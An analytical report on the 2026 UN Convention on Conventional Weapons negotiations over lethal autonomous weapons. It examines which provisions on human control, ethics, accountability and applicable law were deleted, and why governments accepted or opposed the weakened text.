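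The United States probably wants to keep its options open. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Changing that might take little more than a new policy and a software setting. Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could also eventually produce weapons that attack without an operator's approval. A Pentagon planner with such systems in development would prefer a UN text that lets Washington decide whether to allow this.

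Military interest alone does not predict a government's position, however. Ukraine needs autonomy at least as badly as Russia does, since both sides jam each other's drones. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters whose software could keep them on course after they lost their radio signal, although operators still chose the final targets. Yet in Geneva, Ukraine supported the paragraph on legal reviews, spoke against deleting whole paragraphs, and accepted more of the draft than the United States did.

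### What the veto explains

Because the group decides by consensus, two governments could get so much removed from the draft even though most delegations supported it. If the group had decided by majority vote, the Thursday text would probably have passed with few changes.

Having a veto does not explain why the United States and Russia wanted the changes. They opposed the resolutions in the General Assembly too, where they had no veto and lost by more than 150 votes. Austria or Brazil could also have vetoed the weaker report.

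Failure would have been worse for countries that wanted new rules, such as Austria, than for the United States. An American threat to walk away was therefore credible, but an Austrian one was not.

Their size and power may also matter. A small country that blocks a report alone can expect pressure from larger ones, whose help it may soon need on trade or security. Washington and Moscow can tolerate being unpopular in Geneva for longer. But this would be true of any subject on which either of them had strong views.

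### China, India and Israel

Israel's position was closest to the American one and changed at about the same time. Israel abstained on the 2024 resolution, voted against both resolutions in December 2025, and refused to sign the summit document in February 2026. The change of government in Washington is a likelier explanation for the timing than Israel's obvious military interest in such weapons. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, some thirty years before the country's vote changed.

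China, by contrast, abstained on the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and neither opposed nor abstained on the one about military AI, according to the lists in Bruun and colleagues. Hiebert calls its position strategically ambiguous, because it has at times supported some kind of ban while its armed forces try to automate nearly every part of warfare. Researchers at Georgetown University who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. China's abstention suggests that having a large programme is not enough by itself to make a government vote no.

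India seems to have wanted a weaker text than most governments did, but without treating every stronger provision as unacceptable. It shared the American preference for guidelines, and in 2025 it doubted whether a requirement for human control would make clear which phases it covered, from design to use. It had also declined to sign the Seoul blueprint. But it neither opposed the December 2025 resolution nor abstained on it, and in the last week it was willing to work on the manufacture paragraph.

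### Coordination or parallel aims

There is no public evidence that the American and Russian delegations planned the deletions together. The Post's sources describe both delegations reworking the same document on the same day, which could have happened with or without a joint plan. The two delegations' public requests on Wednesday only partly overlapped.

Voting together in New York doesn't show coordination either. Burundi sided with the United States and Russia in both votes, and nobody suggests that it planned its policy on autonomous weapons with Washington. The only documented lobbying is the American approach to at least six countries, which Le Poidevin does not name.

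The East Asia Institute's title describes the events as US–Russian cooperation, but the explanation 谭 quotes from the institute is more modest. It attributes Washington's position to distrust of international oversight of AI, and Moscow's to distrust of the West. Two governments with these separate motives could seek many of the same deletions without talking to each other.

Some cooperation on the final night is still likely. Delegates who spend hours in one room hear each other's proposals, and if Russia asked to remove a sentence that the Americans also disliked, an American lawyer only had to agree. This would have helped both, because a delegation that objects alone gets all the blame and finds it harder to hold out at three in the morning. A joint proposal, or an account from someone in Room 3 of the two teams dividing up the work, would be stronger evidence, but neither has come to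 light.

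## The case for keeping the deleted provisions

Ireland answered the American and Russian case on Wednesday 2 September. Its delegate complained that some speakers had gone through the paragraphs that morning and reduced nearly every one to the bare minimum the law requires. "IHL is a floor, not a ceiling," the delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland argued that the CCW exists partly so that states can agree to do more than IHL requires.

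### The precedent of the mines protocol

The ICRC told the group that it should restate the existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures for the problems these weapons raise. The ICRC had said the same at an earlier session, according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. WILPF thought the group sometimes lost sight of this aim while trying to bridge different positions. As an example, the ICRC cited Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps.

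Article 3 sets general rules, such as the ban on directing these weapons at civilians. Articles 4 to 7 and a technical annex add requirements that no engineer could work out from those rules. Anti-personnel mines must give off at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron, so that an ordinary metal detector can find them. Of the anti-personnel mines an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The provisions also ban attaching booby traps to children's toys.

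Ireland also mentioned these engineering requirements and reminded delegates that their mandate included taking the existing protocols into account. The comparison is a good one because a soldier who lays a mine has much the same problem as a commander who launches an autonomous drone. Both weapons will act later, against someone their user has not seen. The rule of distinction does not specify how long a mine may stay active, so governments negotiated a limit.

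Pakistan read the draft's paragraphs on reviews, testing, training and investigations as describing how a state becomes able to exercise human judgement and control. On this reading, deleting any of these measures weakens the requirement of control, even if the paragraph on control stays the same.

The precedent shows only that CCW parties can go beyond general IHL, not that these particular additions were right. By 1996 armies had used mines for decades, and it was well known that mines went on killing farmers after a war and that plastic ones were hard to find. Governments have far less experience with autonomous weapons. The United States made a similar point when it objected to part of the wording on bias, arguing that state practice was at an early stage.

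The mines protocol also disappointed many of the people who wanted anti-personnel mines banned. They pursued a ban outside the CCW and had a treaty the following year. Campaigners who cite the protocol today are therefore praising a consensus text that earlier campaigners found too weak.

South Korea agreed with Ireland that IHL was the minimum, but thought the group should neither try to go beyond it in every paragraph nor always settle for it. That seems the most useful framing, since it lets delegates debate each addition on its merits.

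The ICRC has also argued for specific rules on practical grounds. It says IHL already restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and that new rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. This argument works better for a precise rule like the eight grams of iron than for some of the deleted wording, since a software company would learn little from an instruction to allow for "ethical considerations".

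### How the campaigners responded

Human Rights Watch went into the last week reasonably happy with the draft. Its representative Bonnie Docherty urged states on Tuesday to adopt the text "in either its current form or a stronger one", in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Anything less, she said, would undo the progress made in 12 years of discussion and three years of drafting. She particularly wanted to keep the paragraph on human judgement and control, with its four measures:

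- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of a weapon meets legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Docherty also asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". She wanted to keep the broad reference to international law, along with the provisions on bias, accountability and predictability. Human Rights Watch would have liked more, including explicit references to human rights law and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but she said these changes "can wait for negotiations". The ICRC had recommended in August that delegates add such a ban to the draft itself.

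Stop Killer Robots similarly argued in its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that states should strengthen the text, not cut it. It also worried that the talks had come to focus so much on legal compliance that delegates might play down the wider importance of human control.

The draft defended human control of weapons only as a way to help armies obey the law, which is a weakness. A government could one day produce test results showing that its drone obeys the law better without people, and it would then have a good argument for removing them. Campaigners who think, for moral reasons, that a person should make the decision would need to say so in the text.

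The first reactions to the adopted report came on Saturday 5 September, before the text was public. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Tom Berendsen, foreign minister of the Netherlands, which had chaired the talks, called the agreement "positive news".

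By Monday Human Rights Watch had published its assessment. It regretted the cuts but considered what was left "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". It also reported that 76 states now supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties, so four more had joined in about a month. (The same briefing put the number of countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument at 130.)

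Seventy of 128 parties is a majority of about 55 per cent. Human Rights Watch called them "voting members", which makes the figure sound more decisive than it is, because the consensus rule prevents a majority from adopting a mandate. The figure does show that the cuts had not driven supporters away.

Docherty's warning on Tuesday is hard to reconcile with the assessment six days later. If anything less than the draft would undo years of progress, a much weaker text could hardly be a sufficient foundation. Human Rights Watch probably chose its words tactically, to discourage cuts before the adoption and afterwards to stop anyone from using the cuts as a reason not to negotiate. The later assessment is probably closer to what it believed, because treaty negotiators could restore every deleted provision.

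Verity Coyle, the organisation's deputy director for arms, was much gloomier in the Washington Post's story of 26 September. "It could mean machines can make life-and-death decisions without human control," she said, according to NV, which quoted her directly after mentioning the deleted check on targets. She expected more harm to civilians, less accountability and "a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare".

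Her remark overstates what the adopted text does. Her own organisation had found that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, and the deleted check was never binding, so armies could already do without it. The remark is more plausible as a forecast, because armies will have one less reason to keep people involved if treaty negotiators start from the weaker text and never restore the check. Van Rooijen told the Post that the two governments could block any significant progress by the "vast majority of states" that wanted a binding treaty.

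### Ethical considerations

The draft referred to ethics once, in the measure on the chain of command. Canada wanted the reference removed. Its delegate said on Wednesday that IHL does not oblige anyone to consider ethics when operating a weapon, and that an undefined concept could blur the line between legal obligations and broader policy, according to the United Nations transcript. Canada was willing to mention ethics in a later paragraph instead, as something states could include in their guidance or instructions to personnel.

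The draft called for a chain of command in which a person could judge whether an attack should go ahead. The best argument for keeping that reference is that a lawful attack can still be wrong. For example, a drone might find five enemy soldiers washing in a river an hour before a ceasefire. They are combatants and have not surrendered, so the law permits an attack. Many officers would leave them alone, but a drone that attacks anyone who matches its target profile will kill them unless someone can call it off.

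A broader moral objection is to machines selecting people as targets at all. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric raised it in a joint appeal on 25 August, six days before the session, writing of such autonomous targeting that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". According to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), they renewed a call from three years earlier and said that the risks had "intensified". They also noted that scientists and engineers who develop these systems had raised the alarm.

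The appeal did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of them on the battlefield, but Stop Killer Robots said in its August briefing that armies were already deploying them, including in Ukraine.

Supporters of the moral objection usually argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone, so people who leave the choice to it treat the victim as an object to be sorted. On that view, even a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would be wrong to use against people.

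The ICRC has legal reasons for the same conclusion. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. The weapons might hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. Another soldier would notice the change when a man drops his rifle and raises his hands, but a sensor may still register a person in uniform beside a weapon. Unlike the moral argument, this one would weaken if the technology became good enough at avoiding such mistakes.

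Bias was one reason Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban on weapons that target people. Its delegate told the group on Wednesday that software can reproduce and reinforce sexism, racism and ableism. None of the drafts in the last week contained such a ban, so the short phrase about ethics was one of the few places where a government could have linked the moral argument to agreed wording.

Canada still had a point about vagueness. One army might think ethics requires it to spare the men in the river, while another might think it must put its own soldiers' lives first and attack. A text that says commanders must be able to assess ethical considerations as well as legal obligations also makes it easier to accuse an officer of breaching the text by carrying out a lawful attack.

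Vague moral language has appeared in this convention's documents before. The CCW's preamble refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" as protection in cases that treaties do not cover. The group's 2019 guiding principles mentioned "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for its further work. The United States and Russia accepted this language in both documents without a definition. In both, however, it is separate from the rules on how to carry out an attack, and Canada wanted roughly the same separation in the draft.

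Canada's compromise would have met the legal objection and kept the idea behind the deleted provisions. The final meeting was closed, so the public cannot tell whether anyone pressed for the compromise that night. The deletion changes little for a commander, who remains free to hold fire for moral reasons. It matters more in future negotiations, where those who want moral limits on the weapons will have to reintroduce the subject.

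### International law or humanitarian law

Human Rights Watch reported that the draft's reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" had been narrowed to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone. According to the United Nations transcript, however, In den Bosch spoke to the preparatory committee of "international law applicable in armed conflict".

Diplomats often use that phrase as another name for IHL, in which case the two accounts agree. But some lawyers would read it more broadly, because parts of human rights law continue to apply during a war. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life does not lapse in wartime, although IHL determines which killings are arbitrary. If In den Bosch was following the wording of the report, Human Rights Watch's "only" is a little too strong.

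Israel favored naming only international humanitarian law (IHL), for consistency and to avoid a broader legal standard. Switzerland asked for accountability under applicable international law and "not just IHL".

Human rights law would make the biggest difference in policing. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier without warning him or trying to capture him first. A police officer may not treat an armed robber that way, because human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, as the ICRC explained in its working paper. So a drone programmed to attack armed men might be lawful over a trench but plainly unlawful over a city street.

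The ICRC sees a real risk that weapons built for war will end up with the police or other security forces. It also mentioned armed groups, criminals and terrorists, and said experience with other weapons had shown how people acquire, modify and misuse them. For example, a government that bought 500 autonomous drones for a war may well consider giving them to its border guards afterward.

The best reply is that the CCW is the wrong convention for this problem. It covers armed conflicts, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and other isolated acts of violence. On this argument, delegates who want rules for police drones should negotiate them elsewhere, with people who know about policing.

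The draft contained no police rules, which there is good reason to leave out. It only mentioned *applicable* international law, meaning law that already governs the situation. The broader wording therefore could not have extended human rights law to a battlefield where it did not apply before, and its supporters cannot claim that it would have given anyone new protection.

Human rights law can offer victims of war a court where they can bring a case against a state, and IHL has no such court. After a German colonel called in an air strike on two fuel tankers in Afghanistan in 2009, a father who had lost two sons took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court ruled that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. But neither the United States nor Russia is now a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so this route would not help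 victims of American drone strikes or of future Russian ones.

Bangladesh gave a broader reason to look beyond IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described an international order built on the prohibition on the use of force, humanitarian law, human rights law and criminal law, which reinforce each other. If an autonomous system shot down a foreign patrol aircraft in peacetime, the main question would be whether the state using it had unlawfully attacked another country, which is governed by the prohibition on the use of force rather than IHL.

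The legal case for narrowing this reference was weaker than Canada's case against the reference to ethics, because international law is a defined concept and the draft already limited the reference to applicable law. The practical loss is modest, since all these bodies of law still bind the same states, whatever the report mentions. Even if negotiators restore the broader wording in a CCW protocol, the convention's scope will still exclude most policing.

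### Accountability for unlawful attacks

Bangladesh's main concern was individual accountability. The delegate objected to replacing "must" with "should" in these paragraphs and argued that if nobody can attribute an unlawful act to a person, nobody can establish responsibility for it. Accountability would then suffer, people would have less to fear from breaking the rule, and the rule would gradually lose authority. Bangladesh wanted to ensure that autonomy would never become "a legal shield", but it did not want commanders, programmers or manufacturers to be automatically liable.

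If a pilot fires a missile at a wedding convoy, investigators can ask the pilot what was on the screen and why it looked like a military target. If an autonomous drone selects the convoy, the commander may say that the drone had passed its tests, the manufacturer that the army used it outside the agreed conditions, and the programmer that a later update changed its behaviour, and all three may be telling the truth. Stop Killer Robots concluded in its March 2026 *Statement on Box V* that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

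Turkey gave the most careful reply in the open meetings. It accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but considered it unsettled how this applies when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention. It did not want the words "must ensure" in a non-binding text to prejudge the answer. Canada added that no state can guarantee that every guilty person will face justice. Canada proposed that states "must take measures to ensure" accountability, which kept the duty and made it possible to fulfil.

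In den Bosch replied to Turkey that the draft included terms such as traceability and predictability because individual responsibility is difficult to establish. Turkey and the supporters of the fuller text agreed that the responsible person may be hard to find, but they drew different conclusions from this: Turkey wanted softer wording, while Bangladesh wanted a firmer duty.

The strongest reply to the accountability argument is that the gap is smaller than it looks and the deletions did not create it. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court ever convicts anyone, and Turkey itself said this principle was not in dispute. Criminal law also does not punish people's honest mistakes, so a gunner who reasonably takes the wedding convoy for a military column has not committed a war crime either. The adopted report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

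This reply works well for claims between states, such as a demand for compensation, but less well for prosecuting individuals. A commander who sends a drone over a town, knowing that its software confuses buses with troop carriers, could be guilty of a crime under existing law. Prosecutors would need to show what the commander knew and what the software did, probably from test reports and the drone's own records, but the adopted text no longer asks for weapons whose behaviour investigators can trace.

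## The case for accepting a weaker text that everyone could join

On 8 September Robert in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference and called the set of elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript. He said it was no single delegation's preferred outcome, since "consensus necessarily requires accommodation". He said he knew each delegation felt it had made difficult concessions, and asked them not to see this as a loss. He thought the CCW could now continue its work on autonomous weapons from a stronger position than ever before.

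In den Bosch had spent three years on the text as chair and was unlikely to call the result small, but failure had been a real possibility. A year earlier, Liu (2025) wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an analysis for the Singapore research school RSIS, that the group might well fail to agree on the outstanding issues. The group had ended 2021 with no conclusions, so In den Bosch could fairly compare his report with having no text at all, as well as with his Thursday draft.

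He also worried that technology would overtake the talks. "If we wait then it almost gets to a stage where you're too late," he told Reuters in March, in the interview that ThePrint carried. That is a reason to accept whatever text is available, provided it makes some difference to the weapons, because otherwise the years spent negotiating it are lost too.

His claim to have run a "transparent and inclusive" process is true of most of the three years, when he published successive drafts and took suggestions from observers, but not of the last night, which observers could not attend.

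### The governments in the middle

The United Kingdom, France, South Korea, Japan and Australia had all reacted well to the Thursday draft, though they did not form a bloc. Canada, Portugal and Singapore had also reacted well. The British delegate was still studying the changes but thought the chair had dealt sensibly with the points raised.

One of their reasons was that the text was not a treaty, so the stakes were lower than they seemed in the debate. Portugal saw "added room for flexibility" in this, according to the United Nations transcript. France called the draft a compilation of elements that could later make up an instrument. Governments can rewrite a bad sentence in such a compilation at the next session, but one in a treaty may bind them for decades. The British delegate expected the material to start discussions among lawyers and engineers elsewhere, which it could do without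 being perfect.

The United States and Russia could have drawn the same conclusion and sought fewer changes to the draft. South Korea urged everyone to propose only changes that were "truly critical", but each government decided for itself which changes qualified.

Japan and South Korea cared most about who took part. Japan told the preparatory committee that it wanted norms to be "both universal and effective". It said the CCW's 128 parties included the major players (UN transcript, 7 September). South Korea warned the next day that separate efforts in different forums would undermine each other.

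The middle governments also expected to add to the text later. France listed four subjects on which the report was incomplete and experts should do more work: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, testing, and how to apply accountability in practice. Germany had also wanted more in the report, but its delegate said that "after a few nights rest" it considered the result excellent, given how many ways the process could have failed.

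France had been willing to accept the Thursday draft, and five days later it welcomed a report with several important provisions missing. It evidently valued consensus more than any particular paragraph. That preference is reasonable, but a government that shows it openly gives others little reason to stop asking for cuts.

### Breadth against strength

Singapore made the general argument most clearly. Its delegate told the committee that many would consider a legally binding instrument the gold standard and that Singapore shared the aspiration, but that a premature one "would not be the gold standard that the world requires". The delegate said the treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons stayed out.

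A weak rule can prevent more unlawful attacks than a strong one if it covers many more weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states with 90 per cent of the world's autonomous weapons would accept a weak rule that prevents 10 per cent of their unlawful attacks, while the states with the other 10 per cent would accept a strong rule that prevents half of theirs. If unlawful attacks are spread in proportion to the weapons, the weak rule prevents 9 per cent of all unlawful attacks and the strong rule 5 per cent. But if the weak rule requires only what armies already do, it prevents none, however many governments accept it.

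States have tried both approaches with landmines. India never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it is a party to the CCW's weaker mines protocol. On 7 September it told the preparatory committee that it did not produce undetectable anti-personnel mines and had made its existing ones detectable. If this account is correct, the weaker protocol led a country outside the treaty to change its mines.

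The 1997 treaty has more than 160 members, which have destroyed tens of millions of mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Singapore had roughly this danger in mind.

The comparison makes the September text look stronger than it is, though. The mines protocol is binding, and it is specific enough that anyone with a metal detector can check whether a mine contains enough iron. The elements are less specific, and they are only advice where they go beyond existing law. The ICRC told the committee that the report restated general principles without turning them into the operational guidance that developers and armed forces need. It called this "a missed opportunity", though "far from a dead end".

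Governments also do not always return to work they have postponed. New Zealand reminded the committee of mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, and called the subject "unfinished business". The CCW last considered proposals for a protocol on these mines two decades ago.

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes two views among policymakers. Some favour an incremental approach, reasoning that even a non-binding outcome can influence behaviour, create a shared understanding and prepare the way for law. Others want wholesale change because they fear that modest steps will close off better ones.

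The group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 give each view some support. India said the 2026 elements built on those principles and made them more concrete, as incremental progress should. But the United States had tried to replace a more demanding paragraph on legal reviews with one of the principles.

Agreed wording can also hide a disagreement. On the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition only "a mixed success", and expected the questions the definition left open to come up again in any future negotiations.

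### How Turkey joined the consensus

Under the consensus rule, a government that dislikes a paragraph can block it, try to change it, or accept it and state for the record how it interprets it. Turkey did the last of these on the evening of Friday 4 September. Treaty lawyers would call this an interpretive declaration, as distinct from a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision's legal effect for the state making it. A non-binding report has no legal effect to exclude or change, but a government may still worry about how others will quote it.

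The paragraph on legal reviews shows this method. Turkey could be bound to review weapons by treaty or by custom, and it ruled out both in its understandings about the word "must". It therefore accepted a "must" that, on Turkey's reading, required nothing new. For Norway, which has joined Additional Protocol I, the same sentence restates a binding duty.

Turkey protected its arms industry in a similar way. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A government buying a Turkish drone might well want the training data for its own legal review, but under Turkey's position it could not cite the report to demand that data.

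It also relied on a sub-paragraph under which the definition of LAWS does not prejudice future understandings. It asked for its statement to appear in the meeting's record and on the convention's website, and In den Bosch agreed.

Turkey conceded that the elements were "a solid basis for carrying this work forward", though not towards a binding treaty. It can no longer easily argue that the group never agreed on the need for control and human judgement.

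Turkey's statement left the wording intact for everyone else. If the United States and Russia had protected their positions in the same way, more of the Thursday draft might have survived, which casts some doubt on the idea that consensus required the deletions. But Turkey had also asked for deletions on Wednesday, and a statement on a website does not prevent other governments from quoting a paragraph. If thirty governments had attached conditions like Turkey's, it would also have been hard to say what the 128 had agreed on.

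One of Turkey's conditions may concern a provision that is no longer in the text. Turkey had recorded its interpretation of a measure on changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Norway told the preparatory committee that the final text left out the requirement for a person to authorise material changes of this kind. The parties therefore seem to have dropped or weakened the measure in the closed meeting, after Turkey spoke.

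Panama used the same technique as Turkey, but to keep the text from reducing anyone's obligations rather than to avoid new ones of its own. It told the committee that nobody could interpret the elements in a way incompatible with existing law, especially the bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

### Austria's reply

Switzerland had said the Thursday draft was the minimum it needed, and Brazil and Belgium had also warned against diluting it. Delegates then weakened it further, but all three governments still joined the consensus. By Tuesday Switzerland was calling the outcome "a positive development", though it regretted that elements it considered central were missing. Other delegations now have reason to doubt Switzerland the next time it calls a text its minimum.

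Austria said the result was "quite below our expectations". It had accepted the loss of the manufacture paragraph on Thursday to get a text that everyone could adopt, and then had to accept the last-minute changes as well. On this view, the supporters of stronger rules made concessions twice to reach consensus.

Brazil made the more serious complaint that the final version failed to recognise some existing obligations, in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC also reported that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been removed. Additional Protocol I already treats attacks as indiscriminate if their effects cannot be limited as the law requires, so part of the missing paragraph restated law that binds most of the governments present. The case for a weak text with broad support assumes that it at least sets a minimum standard,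 but if Brazil is right, that standard is lower than existing law on this point.

The omission does not repeal anything, and none of these critics rejected the report. Austria called it "a solid basis" for negotiations, Mexico said its gaps did not reduce the value of the work, and Norway said, "We just needed a starting point, and now we have one." They disagreed with the middle governments mainly over whether to accept more discussion afterwards. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for whatever mandate could win consensus, while Austria, Ireland and Brazil rejected another round of talks without negotiations.

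Many of the critics were already willing to negotiate on the earlier text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the joint statement of September 2025, in which 42 states called the rolling text of that time a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later, the weaker text gained them the agreement of the reluctant governments, so its value depends on what those governments do with it.

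### Evidence that would decide the question

The American delegation has already shifted a little. In 2025 it denied that the law requires human control and judgement, but on 8 September it praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons will be a better test of In den Bosch's approach than a speech in Geneva. His approach will look sensible if the directive keeps the requirement for human judgement, especially if it also borrows from the UN wording. If the directive drops the requirement, the agreement will have done little to restrain the government that the others weakened the text to accommodate.

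India suggested that the group discuss how states are putting the elements into practice. Those discussions could produce direct evidence, such as a new review procedure or a design that a ministry changed because of the report. If no major military power can name a change after five years, the breadth of the agreement will have been worth very little.

How governments quote the text will also matter. Supporters of the deleted provisions will propose them again. If opponents reply that the group has already settled the matter without them, that would confirm the fear that modest steps prevent better ones.

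The Review Conference in November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This counts against the hope that a text with broad support would soon lead to a strong one. But a fuller text might not have done better, since the same governments would still have had a veto.

The most useful evidence would come from Room 3. If the American or Russian delegation had instructions to block anything close to the Thursday draft, the other delegations had to choose between a weak report and none. If both would have accepted that draft together with a statement like Turkey's, the last concessions achieved nothing.

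## Should a person have to check targets that a machine has picked?

None of the drafts from the last week seems to have required a person to check every target, although The Washington Post claimed that the United States and Russia removed a requirement for people to verify AI-picked targets before a strike. The drafts contained looser measures for keeping people in charge of a weapon, and some of these were removed on the last night.

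### Which clause the Post probably meant

The outlets that retold the Post's story quote the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the deleted text, but they only paraphrase the clause on checking targets. NV wrote that people had to "verify" the targets, and IANS wrote that they had to "review" them. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions, published on 7 September, doesn't mention the clause. Six days earlier, the organisation's Docherty had asked the group to keep all of the draft's measures of human control, so if the adopted text had lost a plain duty to verify targets, Human Rights Watch would probably have put that near the top of its list. More likely, the cut was a few words inside one of the measures.

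The best candidate for a rule that a person must check a machine's targets is the first measure in paragraph 36 of the July draft. It called for a responsible chain of command, and for a person to assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, an observer at the talks, said this assessment concerned a weapon's "critical functions", meaning how it identifies, selects and engages targets. According to the United Nations transcript of Tuesday afternoon, Israel wanted to keep only the part about the chain of command, and China wanted to cut the end of the measure. The United States said the assessment didn't follow logically from the chain of command.

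In den Bosch split one of the measures in two on Thursday. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations saw the beginning as the key part, while many others considered the rest essential. That description fits the measure on the chain of command.

The split seems to have lasted until Friday evening. In August the rule on changing a weapon's mission parameters was the third measure on the list. On Friday Turkey cited it as the fourth, according to the United Nations transcript, so an extra item still came before it when the parties left for Room 3. If that item was the assessment by a person, it was deleted in the closed meeting, as the Post reported. The reference to ethics would have been deleted with it, so two of the deletions in the Post's story may come from the same few lines.

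This match is likely, but the Post may instead have meant the rule on mission parameters, under which only a person could authorise certain changes to a weapon's targets or orders. Norway later said that this requirement was missing from the final text. 谭 adds that the Post compared the deleted provisions with the Pentagon's own directive, including its reliance on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. But that comparison is weak evidence, since checking a weapon system can simply mean testing it before use.

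"Verify" is probably too strong a word. Norway said on Tuesday that the July draft made clear that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. On that reading, a person could have assessed the legal obligations before launch without seeing the particular vehicle that a drone later chose.

A stricter rule would also have fit poorly with paragraph 25, which defines these weapons by their ability to attack without an operator's intervention. If a person had to verify every target, nobody could use that ability, so the rule would in effect have banned autonomous attacks. Sri Lanka came close to asking for this when it said that real-time control was required, but most of the draft's defenders did not.

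### The measures of human control and what became of them

| Measure | Changes before the closed meeting | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Apparently given its own sub-paragraph on Thursday | Probably kept, since even the United States called it always necessary |
| Assessment by a person of legal obligations and ethical considerations | Apparently split off on Thursday | Ethics gone; the assessment probably gone or rewritten |
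| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale | Number of engagements dropped in August | Probably kept in some form |
| Only a person may authorise changes to mission parameters | Applied to "material" changes from Thursday | Authorisation by a person gone, according to Norway |
| Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | United States and China wanted it qualified | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch listed |

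In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the adopted elements require control and human judgement, specify how people exercise them and include "relevant measures", according to the United Nations transcript. The general requirement therefore remains, but its details were weakened.

Those details were never very demanding. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration for an attack, and that two of the measures required only that a user *can* limit or deactivate a weapon. The United States also found "can" too weak in the measure on limits, and its delegate said that people have to actually limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it.

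In August, In den Bosch had removed the most concrete limit, which was on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself. Denmark welcomed this. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" covered the same idea, but it wanted the explicit limit back to make the guidance as concrete as possible. It thought that capping the number of attacks before someone has to reauthorise the weapon was a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the limit back. On Thursday, In den Bosch said his paragraph followed the language of the group's 2023 report, which Digital Watch describes as covering types of targets, duration and scope, so he probably left out the limit on engagements.

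Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were requirements. Australia could not accept wording that demanded them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted the text to say that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. The ICRC thought every item was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the specifics varied. Norway called In den Bosch's opening sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have been the only way to get the list adopted, but a weapons designer can't tell from it whether the measures are required.

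The American delegation did not reject human involvement as such, but it resisted a fixed formula for it. On Tuesday it said that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It also proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, partly in answer to Ireland's worry that hours might pass between a commander's decision and the strike. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, says that Washington has consistently opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control".

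### Ten drones over a field

Suppose an army expects enemy armour to cross some farmland near the front. A commander sends ten drones over an area of three kilometres by four for thirty minutes. Each drone carries one explosive charge, and its software attacks anything it classifies as an armoured vehicle. Six armoured vehicles enter the area in that time. A farmer also drives a tractor there, which the software mistakes for a seventh. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link to five of the drones.

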